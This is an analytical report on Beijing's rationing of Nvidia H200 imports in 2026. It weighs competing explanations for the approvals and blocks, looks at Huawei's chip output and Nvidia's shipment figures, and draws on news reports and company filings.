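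Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies than the 910C, probably because defects, a persistent problem at SMIC, spoil a smaller share of small dies than of large ones. The new chip makes up for some of the lost computing power by working directly with very short numbers, which the 910C cannot do. It performs 2,000 trillion calculations a second on 4-bit numbers, about what an H200 does on 8-bit numbers. Developers can often shorten a finished model's numbers to 4 bits without spoiling its answers, but training generally needs longer ones. The 950 series may therefore be roughly comparable to the H200 for inference, as analysts say, but it is weaker for training.

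Huawei's production plans also suggest a focus on inference. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the part of inference in which a model processes the user's request. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

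Epoch AI expects Huawei to make enough Ascend chips in 2026 to match, on paper, the computing power of 880,000 H100s. The 400,000 H200s approved in January equal 45 per cent of that, and the 2 million that Chinese companies had asked for equal more than twice that total. The main limit on Huawei's production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese factories were only beginning to produce replacements in quantity.

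Liang reported in August that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved overseas sales of its AI chips in September because demand in China exceeded supply. The price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. TrendForce cites a report that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, gave ByteDance chips it had meant to use itself.

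### The tools of rationing

To ration H200 chips, officials needed to decide who could buy them, how many each buyer could have and what buyers could do with them. Reports between December 2025 and August 2026 mention several methods, but not all of them came into use.

Case-by-case approval allowed Beijing to ration imports. The Financial Times reported in December that buyers would probably have to apply and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. In practice, the NDRC had to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, published in August. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that when the government prepared in July to let in a limited number of chips, companies again had to explain why they needed Nvidia's chip and not a Chinese one. This procedure lets officials approve a training cluster and refuse a chatbot service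 without publishing a rule that Washington could object to or that Chinese companies could hold them to.

The domestic purchase quota is less certain. In December officials were considering capping each company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to the Chinese chips it had bought or planned to buy, according to Tom's Hardware. On 7 January RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* cited a report by The Information that Beijing was expected to make buying Chinese chips compulsory.

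Only MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (29 January 2026) reported that the government had adopted the quota. It said Alibaba, ByteDance and others had won approval under a rule that fixed the ratio of Nvidia chips to Chinese ones at 70 to 30. The Reuters story about the approvals that LexisNexis reposted mentions a quota only as something Beijing had discussed, and Wang and Delach later described it as a possibility the government was exploring. MLex may have had better sources, or officials may have mentioned the ratio as one of the conditions they were still finalising. Until other evidence appears, the quota is best regarded as a serious proposal that may have taken effect.

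A 70:30 rule would have been harder to meet if it applied to spending rather than to the number of chips. If it applied to the number of chips, the buyers of 400,000 H200s would have needed about 171,000 Chinese chips, which three companies of this size might have bought anyway. If it applied to spending, they would have had to buy about 32 billion yuan of Chinese chips to go with 75 billion yuan of H200s. That was enough for more than 350,000 910Cs at the January price, and Huawei would have struggled to supply so many.

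A fixed ratio also makes more sense as a way to guarantee sales to Chinese chipmakers than as a stopgap. As Chinese factories produced more chips and companies bought more of them, the rule would have let those companies import more H200s, when their need for imports should have been shrinking. To prevent this, officials would have had to keep changing the ratio or set a separate limit on total imports.

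A distinction between training and inference first appeared as an import condition in July. The January reports mention no such condition, although officials had been describing the shortage as one of training chips since December. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026) relays reports that Beijing would reserve the H200 for training, direct companies to Chinese processors, including Huawei's, for inference, and allow fewer than 200,000 H200 chips in total. Analysts quoted by Feng called the July plan a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the training bottleneck for a while and give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

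A rule reserving H200s for training would be hard to enforce. The same chip can train a model at night and answer users' questions in the morning, and an inspector would need the operator's records to tell which it was doing. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent depend on the government's goodwill in many other matters, which gave them a reason to comply, and they already had good commercial reasons to save their best chips for training.

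In December, officials also considered barring the H200 from sensitive industries, including finance and energy. Bloomberg's report of 8 January about a bar on using the chips in critical infrastructure suggests that a version of this proposal survived. The limit on the national total that Nikkei reported was also a proposal. No published rule followed, although approving a set number of chips for three companies has much the same effect.

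### Was there really a shortage?

The case for rationing fails if Xiang Ligang was right that China had idle computing centres and felt no shortage after it stopped buying the H20. According to Geopolitechs, he also argued that China could use its existing capacity better by linking centres in different regions and sending work to those with room.

Governments had led many of the projects to build such centres, and Huawei had won 60 per cent of the chip orders for them in 2024, according to figures in a commentary translated by ChinaTalk. ByteDance can be short of computing power even while a government centre filled with Huawei's Ascend chips sits half idle. The centre may be in the wrong place or have too few chips for a large training run, and ByteDance would have to adapt its code to use it.

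Linking regions would help inference more than training. A centre in Inner Mongolia can process a query from Shanghai with a delay the user hardly notices. Training is much harder to spread out, because the chips have to exchange results at every step and distance slows the whole run. The centres Xiang wanted to link also contained different kinds of chips, which makes joint training harder still.

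The halt in H20 purchases was also a poor test of the need for H200s. Companies had bought H20s in large numbers before the halt and could go on using them. The H20 was also weak for training, so losing further deliveries made little difference to the supply of chips suitable for that work. According to McGuire, DeepSeek repeatedly said that computing power was its greatest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. The company had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Rising prices in 2026 are further evidence against a glut, though more expensive memory caused part of the rise.

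The slow pace of the imports is a stronger objection than the idle centres. The first sizeable deliveries to mainland China came only in August 2026, more than half a year after the January approval. A government that urgently needed the chips could surely have settled its conditions sooner. Washington caused some of the delay by holding up licences early in the year, but it had cleared about ten buyers by May. The companies did face a shortage, but officials seem to have been able to tolerate it for some time.

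### Renting computing power abroad

They could bear it perhaps partly because Chinese companies had another way to use advanced chips. American rules stopped these companies from owning such chips but let them rent access through the cloud, as McGuire explains. A Chinese company could send its code and data to a foreign data centre, train a model on chips that Nvidia could not sell in China, and bring the finished model home.

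Xinzhi Observatory claimed that China's leading model builders had been doing this at scale for some time, and that this explained the market's calm reaction to the H200 offer. Its account of the law is doubtful. It described Nvidia selling its best chips to Chinese cloud companies, which could rent them out without breaking the American ban because they owned the chips. But the ban also covered ownership by Chinese cloud companies. The lawful method was to rent from a foreign owner. ChinaTalk warns its readers to treat the outlet's claims with caution.

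Companies asked for about 2 million H200s while they could legally rent better chips, so they evidently did not think renting was enough. Renting a large cluster for years is expensive, and a company may not want to send its most valuable code and its users' data to a facility that someone else controls.

Renting was in one respect riskier for Beijing than importing, because a ban on rentals, unlike a halt to H200 sales, could take away computing power that Chinese companies were already using. Xinzhi Observatory acknowledged that the cloud gave the United States a "valve" and an "observation window" on Chinese AI. Rent also went to foreign data centres, and Chinese officials could not easily make their operators buy Ascend chips.

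The case for imports therefore remains even though companies can rent computing power abroad, but renting helps explain why the ration could be small. A company that trained some of its models abroad needed fewer H200s at home and could wait longer for them.

In August 2026 regulators tried a compromise between importing and renting. They directed companies to keep most of their American-licensed H200s in Hong Kong instead of on the mainland, Tom's Hardware reported. In principle, this would have eased the shortage of computing power while leaving mainland data centres to Chinese chipmakers. But Hong Kong did not have the electricity to run so many chips, which suggests that computing power was not the officials' main concern.

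## Why the answer changed within two weeks

On 28 January, Reuters called the approval "a shift in position" in a report that The Standard ran as *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. It is unclear whether the government had reversed a decision, because it may not have made a firm one. Officials had been talking to companies about the chip since December, almost always in private, and what they said changed from week to week.

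### What officials said in December

The NDRC and MIIT had overseen purchases of AI chips since the first American controls in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, and they led the meetings of 10 December at which companies had to estimate their demand. Geopolitechs lists three considerations that, according to people familiar with the matter, were guiding the government:

- Purchases must not undermine the long-term goal of self-sufficiency, and could only be a temporary way to ease the shortage of training chips.
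- Officials might limit each company's H200s according to how many Chinese chips it bought and used.
- They would convey the decision through window guidance and not announce it in public.

Of the three points, only the self-sufficiency test is a reason for or against buying. The other two concern how to limit purchases and how to tell the companies, which suggests that officials were already considering a partial approval. Still, the Financial Times' sources said that week that regulators had made no final decision, as quoted in *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy. Trivium thought large-scale imports unlikely. On 12 December it wrote that officials were "struggling mightily" with whether to allow the chip and on what conditions.

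The Chinese government said very little in public. When a reporter asked on 9 December whether China would allow the purchases, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that China had "always advocated mutually beneficial cooperation" with the United States. Geopolitechs found this notably warm. When Washington reopened sales of the H20, the Ministry of Commerce had told the United States to abandon "zero-sum thinking". But Guo used a stock phrase that did not commit the government to anything.

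Window guidance makes a reversal hard to identify. When officials give instructions at a meeting instead of publishing a rule, outsiders have no old and new texts to compare and must rely on what each company remembers and chooses to tell a journalist. Officials can tighten or loosen such instructions within hours without admitting that they have changed their minds.

### Conflicting reports in January

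In the first week of January, officials asked some companies to pause their H200 orders. On 8 January, Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q* reported that officials were preparing to allow purchases for "select commercial use" by the end of March. Organisations barred from buying the chips, such as state-owned enterprises, could still apply for individual review. The pause is compatible with the planned approval if officials wanted companies to wait until the terms were ready.

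The instruction of 13 January is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's report. The Information called the instruction "deliberately vague", according to a summary by Reuters reporter Kachwala. Officials told companies to buy H200s only when "necessary" and did not make clear what that meant. They also planned to meet more companies, possibly with new guidance. Neither Kachwala's summary nor Reuters' own story names the companies that officials summoned, so ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent may not have been among them.

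The table sets out the sequence by the dates of the reports.

| Date | What officials reportedly did | Outlook for a large internet company |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 December | Asked for estimates of demand and promised guidance | Undecided |
| 7 January | Asked some companies to pause orders | On hold |
| 8 January | Prepared to allow some commercial purchases | Good |
| 13–14 January | Told companies to buy only when necessary, and customs agents that the chip could not enter | Poor |
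| 15 January | Drafted limits on the total number of chips | Uncertain |
| 23 January | Let three companies discuss the quantities they needed | Good |
| 28 January | Approved more than 400,000 chips for those three | Approved, on unsettled terms |

Nikkei reported planned limits on 15 January, one day after Reuters broke the news of the customs instruction, according to Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). Trivium published a note the same day titled *Will China block H200 imports or not?*, so at least one specialist firm still considered the matter open.

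By Friday 23 January, regulators had "recently" given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare their purchases, according to *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Advisor Perspectives. The change therefore took ten days at most. Officials had already made the decision in outline before the news of 28 January, which added a number.

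Bloomberg said the new guidance conflicted with the reports of a block. Its own stories of 8 and 23 January, read alone, show steady progress towards approval and no reversal. Between those dates, The Information and Reuters reported that the government was blocking imports. All three outlets relied on anonymous sources, who may have been hearing from different officials. Still, the block was more than a misunderstanding, since Reuters had three sources for the customs instruction and other outlets reported its effects.

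### DeepSeek's approval

Two days after the report on the three large companies, Reuters reported in *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* that DeepSeek had permission too, citing two people familiar with the matter but giving no quantity. The sources said the industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, subject to conditions that officials were still finalising. One source said the NDRC was deciding those conditions.

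Trivium was again cautious, titling its 3 February note *Did Beijing just approve H200 imports for DeepSeek?* In March, a Reuters text reposted by LexisNexis called all four January approvals "preliminary". That is probably the right word, because two ministries had agreed that the companies could buy the chips, but a third body had not yet said on what terms.

### Was "necessary" the rule all along?

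The policy may not have changed. On 13 January the rule was that companies could buy H200s when necessary, and by the end of the month officials had decided that four companies' purchases were necessary. This would explain why nobody announced the end of the block, and it fits the case-by-case procedure that the Financial Times had described in December. The customs instruction could also fit, because if every import needed approval, customs officers would turn away chips that arrived without it, and no company is reported to have had approval on 13 January.

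The exemptions that The Information and Reuters described were for research and universities, but the approval covered more than 400,000 chips for three commercial companies. A university exception could not plausibly cover that. Either the sources had mentioned only one example from a longer list, or officials widened the meaning of "necessary" over the following days, which would have changed the policy without changing its wording.

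A list of acceptable uses from 13 January would show how strict the block was. If it already included training commercial models, the block was milder than the companies believed. The dates of the companies' applications would also help. If ByteDance had submitted a justification in December and received its answer in late January, officials could have been working through a queue the whole time.

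### Pressure from the large companies

Reuters and Bloomberg both interpreted the approval as a sign that Beijing was putting the needs of its large internet companies first. A Taiwan-based expert quoted by Semafor also thought that the industry's "extreme hunger for high-quality computing power" was taking priority. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, told Reuters in December that cloud companies were placing large orders and "lobbying the government to relax restrictions on a conditional basis", and the January approval did come with conditions.

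The quantities also suggest that the companies had some success. Bloomberg reported on 8 January that Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia privately that they were interested in more than 200,000 H200s. Together, that is more than 400,000, about the total that officials approved for three companies. In July, officials planned to admit fewer than 200,000 chips, "less than half what the companies requested early this year", according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), which implies that the requests came to around 400,000 or more. The January figure may therefore be roughly what the companies asked for rather than a ration that officials calculated.

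That would make the approval generous in quantity, which the companies had argued for, but one of Reuters' sources said the terms were too restrictive for them to place orders.

The companies wanted the chips as much on 12 January as on 28 January, and officials had asked for estimates of that demand a month before they imposed the block, so demand alone does not explain the timing. Two developments may have strengthened the companies' case in the meantime. News on 16 January that makers of H200 parts had stopped work showed that the offer might lapse while Beijing deliberated. Some companies may also have already committed money. The Decoder mentions a report that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders, though Nvidia replied that it does not take payment for undelivered orders.

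No source describes a company using either argument on an official. A record of a petition or meeting between 14 and 23 January would be much better evidence than the companies' general demand for chips. DeepSeek's approval is weak evidence that officials cared about who was training leading models and not only about who could lobby hardest, because it was a start-up with far less commercial influence than the other three. But DeepSeek was also the most celebrated AI company in China, so it may not have needed to lobby.

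### Huang's visit and a signal to Washington

One of Reuters' sources said officials granted the approvals during Huang's trip to China, and Huang said afterwards that he had met government officials there, according to Business Recorder. Earlier in the month, Nvidia executives had indicated that the company had not spoken directly to Beijing about approval. Huang may have persuaded the officials during his trip, but the timing alone does not establish that he did.

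Huang's meetings in China could have influenced the later step, when officials approved a quantity, but not the change of direction. Bloomberg reported the approval in principle on the day he landed in Shanghai, and described it as already granted. Officials could have timed the decision to his arrival, since they would have expected him for routine annual celebrations. But Huang dismissed the report the next day, which would be strange if they had meant the approval as a courtesy to him.

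Beijing was more plausibly sending a signal to Washington. In December, an analyst at a Chinese chip design company, quoted by Geopolitechs, predicted that Beijing would be more likely to approve the H200 if relations with the United States improved, and might refuse it to show toughness if they worsened. Trump was due to visit China in April, which gave Beijing a reason to be friendly.

An American decision may also have played a part. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 4 February that the US government had said about two weeks earlier that it would license a sale to ByteDance. That puts the American promise at around 21 January, within days of Beijing's approval in principle for the same company. The promise was hardly a concession, since Trump had announced the sale in December and Nvidia had not accepted the conditions,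 which included checks on its customers to keep the chips from the Chinese military. But Beijing may have waited to see whether Washington would license a named Chinese buyer before committing itself. Washington may equally have acted because it had heard that Beijing was softening, or the two governments may have reached the same stage of their paperwork by coincidence.

Other details do not fit with a goodwill gesture. The foreign ministry declined to confirm the approval, and Wang and Delach note that another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, again described American chip restrictions in January as part of a coercive technology policy. DeepSeek was also an odd choice of buyer for a government hoping to please Washington. On 28 January, Reuters reported a senior American lawmaker's allegation that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models later used by the Chinese military. DeepSeek's approval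 was reported two days later.

A wish to send Washington a friendly signal also does not explain the block, because relations did not improve sharply between 13 and 23 January. This explanation would be much stronger with evidence that Chinese diplomats told American officials about the approval before the companies heard of it.

### A government that had not made up its mind

The remaining possibility is that Beijing had no settled policy to reverse. Trivium had described officials as struggling over the H200 in December, and they may still have been struggling in mid-January when American licences became possible. Beijing had published no rule against the chip, so a licensed shipment might have arrived while the ministries were still arguing. An instruction to customs would have prevented that and given the ministries more time to decide.

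This account better explains why the instruction was vague. Beijing would have had little reason to be vague if it had already decided on a ban, and it would have named the number if it had decided on a quota. Officials who did not yet know which purchases they would allow had good reason to say "necessary" without elaborating. Nikkei reported one day after the news of the block that officials were drafting limits on volume, which is also what one would expect if the block was a holding measure.

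In the first week of January, officials had already asked companies to wait, but companies had strong reasons not to. Requests far exceeded Nvidia's stock, so whoever ordered first would be served first. Officials may have used such severe wording because they decided that only something close to a ban would stop companies from signing contracts before the terms existed. However, the urgent instruction to customs looks premature, since Nvidia did not plan to deliver before March.

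The order of events is a second difficulty for this account. If officials were holding the chips back until they had terms, the terms should have come before the approval. On 23 January they intended to make purchases of Chinese chips a condition but had set no number, Advisor Perspectives reported. MLex reported on 29 January that the approvals came under a fixed ratio, which would mean that officials agreed on the number within six days and then approved the purchases, as this account predicts. But Reuters' sources said on 30 January that the conditions were still undecided. If they were right, the ministries approved the purchases first and left the hardest question to the NDRC.

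Divided governments often reach decisions this way. But the reports show what each body did, not what it wanted, so the ministries may have shared out the work without disagreeing. Records of the December and January meetings would show whether anyone had argued for a refusal.

Of the four accounts, indecision explains the most about the two weeks, including the vague wording and the unfinished terms. It does not explain why Beijing eventually approved the imports. The most likely reason for that is the companies' need for training chips. A smaller piece of evidence, the date customs agents received new orders, would help test the indecision account. In its story on the approval, Reuters mentioned the earlier instruction to keep the H200 out but did not say that officials had withdrawn it. If the instruction was still in force on 28 January, customs agents had orders to turn away a chip that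 three companies had permission to buy.

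## How each explanation fits what happened from February to November 2026

With some stretching, each explanation can account for both the block and the approval in January 2026. Their predictions differ much more for the period after Beijing had approved a first batch of H200s and Washington had begun to license them. Distrust of American technology has two rows in the table because fear of a backdoor and fear of a supply cut-off lead to different policies.

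| Explanation | Who gets H200s | How many | For what use | What would make Beijing allow more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Companies whose work Chinese chips cannot do | Few, and fewer as Chinese output grows | Training | Chinese chips failing to improve |
| Fear of a backdoor | Commercial companies, but no state bodies | Any number, outside sensitive systems | Anything not sensitive | Convincing proof that the chips are safe |
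| Fear of a cut-off | Companies that also keep using Chinese chips | A limited share of each company's chips, bought while supply lasts | Anything | Steadier American policy |
| Leverage over Washington | Any company | More or fewer as the talks go well or badly | Anything | An American concession |
| Need for computing power | Developers of leading models | Enough to relieve the shortage | Training | A worse shortage |

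The chips would go to companies training large models whether officials mainly wanted to protect Huawei or to get more computing power. But when the shortage gets worse, officials who mainly wanted computing power would let in more H200s, while those who mainly wanted to protect Huawei would put up with the shortage.

### Who was holding up the chips

A lack of H200 deliveries is evidence about Beijing's policy only if Washington had licensed the chips and Nvidia was willing to ship them. The table shows whose decision mattered most at each step.

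| Date in 2026 | What happened or was reported | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Nvidia had sold no H200s to China | Washington's and Beijing's |
| 5 March | Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China | Nvidia's |
| Mid-May | Washington had licensed about ten buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing | Beijing's |
| 8 July | Chinese officials planned to admit a limited number, perhaps under 200,000 | Beijing's |
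| 18 August | ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each | Beijing's |
| 6 November | About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong | Mainly Beijing's |
| 16 November | The US government filed new rules on chips and remote access | Washington's |
| 17 November | Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips | Nvidia's, for reasons it did not give |

The February entry provides little evidence about Beijing. David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that no H200s had been sold, Bloomberg Government reported. The State Department's security review was still holding up licences then. Nvidia (2026) told shareholders in its quarterly filing of 26 August that Washington had begun granting licences in February, but only for "small amounts" and specific customers, and that the Chinese government had restricted even those sales. Beijing was therefore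 already an obstacle, but the US limits meant it could not have imported 400,000 chips that month even if it had wanted to.

In March Nvidia itself decided to stop making AI chips for China after months of uncertainty about both governments, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). That does not explain the missing deliveries either, because Nvidia's stock at the end of December was already more than enough to fill the January approval. The decision mainly shows that Nvidia had stopped counting on large Chinese orders. In the first half of its financial year (ended 26 July), it also took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need.

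By mid-May Washington was no longer the main obstacle. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn among the licensed buyers. The companies had reportedly pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Reuters' sources said a change on the American side had prompted the guidance, but it was unclear what had changed. Later that month Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China and was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed", according to The Straits Times.

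Reports differ on how many chips each American licence covered. Engadget, following Reuters, puts the limit at 75,000. The Financial Times put it at 100,000 in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The limit could have risen or varied between buyers. Ten licences for 100,000 chips each would total a million, more than the 850,000 that CNAS thought the American cap would allow, which is slight evidence for the lower figure. The Commerce Department gave Congress a list of the applications, but it is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is right. Even at 75,000 each, the American licences would have let ten buyers import 750,000 H200s.

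### What Beijing let in

Chinese officials began to loosen the restrictions in July, when Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek heard that they would be allowed to buy some H200s, mainly for training. The Information's two sources said that soaring demand for AI chips had helped to persuade the government. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, gave Feng a similar reason, that domestic chips were unlikely to meet that demand soon. The planned total of under 200,000 H200s was still modest, since a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

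Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs American export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Washington was still approving new buyers for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, and the latest included a unit of ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker.

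In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators steered the rest to Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory. The Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow. This is the most direct statement of a motive in the period, although it comes from anonymous sources.

Imports never became much larger. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story of 6 November, cites one person saying that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. If "several" means five, these companies had obtained about 50,000 in total, an eighth of what Beijing had reportedly approved in January. Three people said that small quantities had also come through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale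 imports.

Meanwhile, the shortage was getting worse. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier and four times what Nvidia had quoted in December 2025 for a module of eight. The other expensive parts in a server and the rise in memory prices can hardly account for a fourfold difference.

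### Do the figures agree?

Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. The next table converts this and the other figures at $27,000 per chip, the price Nvidia was quoting in December.

| | Chips | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by Beijing in January | 400,000 | $10.8 billion |
| Upper limit of Beijing's July plan | 200,000 | $5.4 billion |
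| Sold in the quarter to 26 July | under 33,000 | under $0.9 billion |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October | 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | 600,000 | $16.2 billion |

The July row comes from the August filing, in which Nvidia said that Hopper shipments to China were less than 1 per cent of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue. This agrees well with the reported deliveries, since the 20,000 chips that reached ByteDance and Tencent would have cost about $540 million, or 0.6 per cent of that revenue. The $2.4 billion was also small for Nvidia, at 2.2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the following quarter.

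The figure for Hong Kong is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Over the two quarters, Nvidia sold at most about 122,000 chips to China, and American export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. Chinese companies therefore cannot have bought 600,000 licensed H200s by 25 October, unless they paid a small fraction of the expected price.

Most of the chips in Hong Kong may still have belonged to Nvidia. A company books a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips in Nvidia's own warehouse would not appear in its revenue. According to the August filing, Nvidia stores many of its products in Hong Kong and distributes them from there. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported the same month that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. With the 89,000 it sold in the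 autumn quarter, the total is nearly 600,000, although some of those had already gone to the mainland.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a stockpile of this size. If an H200 costs Nvidia a quarter of its sale price, which is the average for Nvidia's products, 500,000 of them would have cost about $3.4 billion. The company had $31.6 billion of inventory in July. The $0.4 billion charge would then cover only about an eighth of the stockpile, so Nvidia must have expected to sell most of the chips somewhere.

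American tariffs make this account less convincing. Nvidia said it had to pay the 25 per cent tariff on licensed H200s itself and could not pass any of it on to customers. The tariff on 600,000 chips at full price would be about $4 billion. It would be odd for Nvidia to pay so much to move chips to Hong Kong before anyone had bought them. The tariff may have applied to a lower declared value, or the two people who gave Reuters the 600,000 figure may have counted chips that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese buyers but not yet moved.

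The August filing came out too early to settle the question, and it does not give a number of chips. Nvidia's revenue is the more reliable of the two figures, because a listed company faces legal penalties for misreporting its sales. But 89,000 is still an estimate, since some of the sales may have been of other Hopper chips and the actual price may have differed from the December quotation. Chinese companies had probably bought roughly 100,000 H200s by late October and brought about half of them to the mainland.

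### Nvidia's halt and the American rules of November

Kress announced the halt in her first earnings call as interim chief executive, the week after Jensen Huang resigned. "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," she said, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

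The new American rules had appeared a day earlier. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says they are meant to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China need a licence for the chips they use. Because of worries about smuggling, the rules also require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The rules took effect on 19 November.

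The rules may not explain the halt, because their main provisions concern rented computing power and chips in other countries, and H200s sold to a named Chinese buyer already needed a licence. Kress also announced the halt on the 17th without saying when the shipments had stopped, so Nvidia could have decided to stop them weeks before the rules appeared.

Nvidia may have had other reasons. It was paying the tariff itself, and Beijing was blocking most of the chips. The company was also becoming more cautious about national security. On the same call, Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing technology research institute,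 thought the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself (Tao and Chi, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, 2026).

Any of these could have caused the halt on its own, so the halt is weak evidence about Beijing's motives. It would be much stronger evidence if Nvidia disclosed that Chinese buyers had cancelled orders on official instructions. The best period for judging the four explanations is mid-May to early November, when Washington had licensed far more chips than Beijing was willing to let in.

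### The orders for three million weaker cards

In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with American export limits. The orders exceed the total number of cards Nvidia shipped to China in 2025, by IDC's count. At list prices the cards would cost over $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 each.

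These orders could be the best test of Beijing's motives, because they should not need an American licence. In August Nvidia said it could still ship uncontrolled products to China, including workstation cards, a category that probably covers the RTX Pro 5500. If the cards did not arrive, Beijing would most likely be the reason.

If officials were protecting Huawei, we would expect them to be stricter about the RTX Pro 5500 than about the H200, as they had been about the H20. Admitting 3 million of these cards would make it very hard to argue that they were holding back the H200 for Huawei's sake. It would also be evidence against a general fear of backdoors in American chips.

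The reports do not establish whether Beijing allowed the cards in. The companies are unlikely to have ordered $35 billion worth of hardware if they were sure that officials would block it, but in December they had asked for 2 million H200s without permission. Nvidia's results suggest that few of the cards had been delivered by 25 October. Its revenue outside data centres, which includes workstation cards, rose only from $7.2 billion to $8.2 billion in the quarter. However, Nvidia may count cards for servers under another category, and large deliveries might not have been due yet. For now, the orders show how badly the companies needed chips, but they do not support or weaken any explanation of what Beijing wanted.

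### Protection and the need for computing power

The evidence fits all four predictions of the protection explanation well. The known recipients were large developers of AI models. Officials told companies to use the H200 for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. The quantities fell from 400,000 in the January approval to under 200,000 in the July plan, and to about 10,000 per company in practice, while Huawei and Cambricon were making more chips. Beijing did not approve large imports even when unofficial prices tripled. The instruction to keep chips in Hong Kong also fits this explanation well, because it reserved the mainland's data centres for Chinese chips.

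The protection explanation still has a problem, because Chinese chipmakers were selling everything they made, so another 100,000 H200s for training would have taken few sales from Huawei in 2026. Officials may have been thinking about Huawei's customers in later years, which fits the record, but if so, Beijing gave up a lot of computing power for a benefit that may come late or not at all.

The need explanation fits who received the chips and how they were used, but it fits poorly with the number they received. An extra 10,000 chips could supplement a company's existing cluster but probably could not train a leading model alone. If the shortage had been Beijing's main worry, it would not have left companies to pay four times Nvidia's price while hundreds of thousands of H200s sat across the border from Shenzhen.

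The rationing explanation still fits some of the evidence well. The July plan followed a surge in demand, and no other explanation accounts so well for Beijing letting in any chips at all. Officials may also have thought the shortage was tolerable because Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad. The American rules of 16 November make renting harder, which should increase the need for chips in China. If officials were relying on rented capacity, they are now likely to release a good part of the stock in Hong Kong. If they keep it out even after Chinese companies lose access to foreign data centres, the protection explanation will look much stronger.

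### Fear of backdoors and fear of a cut-off

Fear of a backdoor would explain why commercial companies got the chips before state bodies, but not why ByteDance could bring in 10,000 rather than 100,000. Having fewer of the chips on the mainland would limit the damage from an attack, but officials worried about spying would have started with companies that hold less personal data than ByteDance and Tencent. Hong Kong was also a strange place to send the rest, because a Chinese company that trains its models there still has to put its code and data on the suspect chips.

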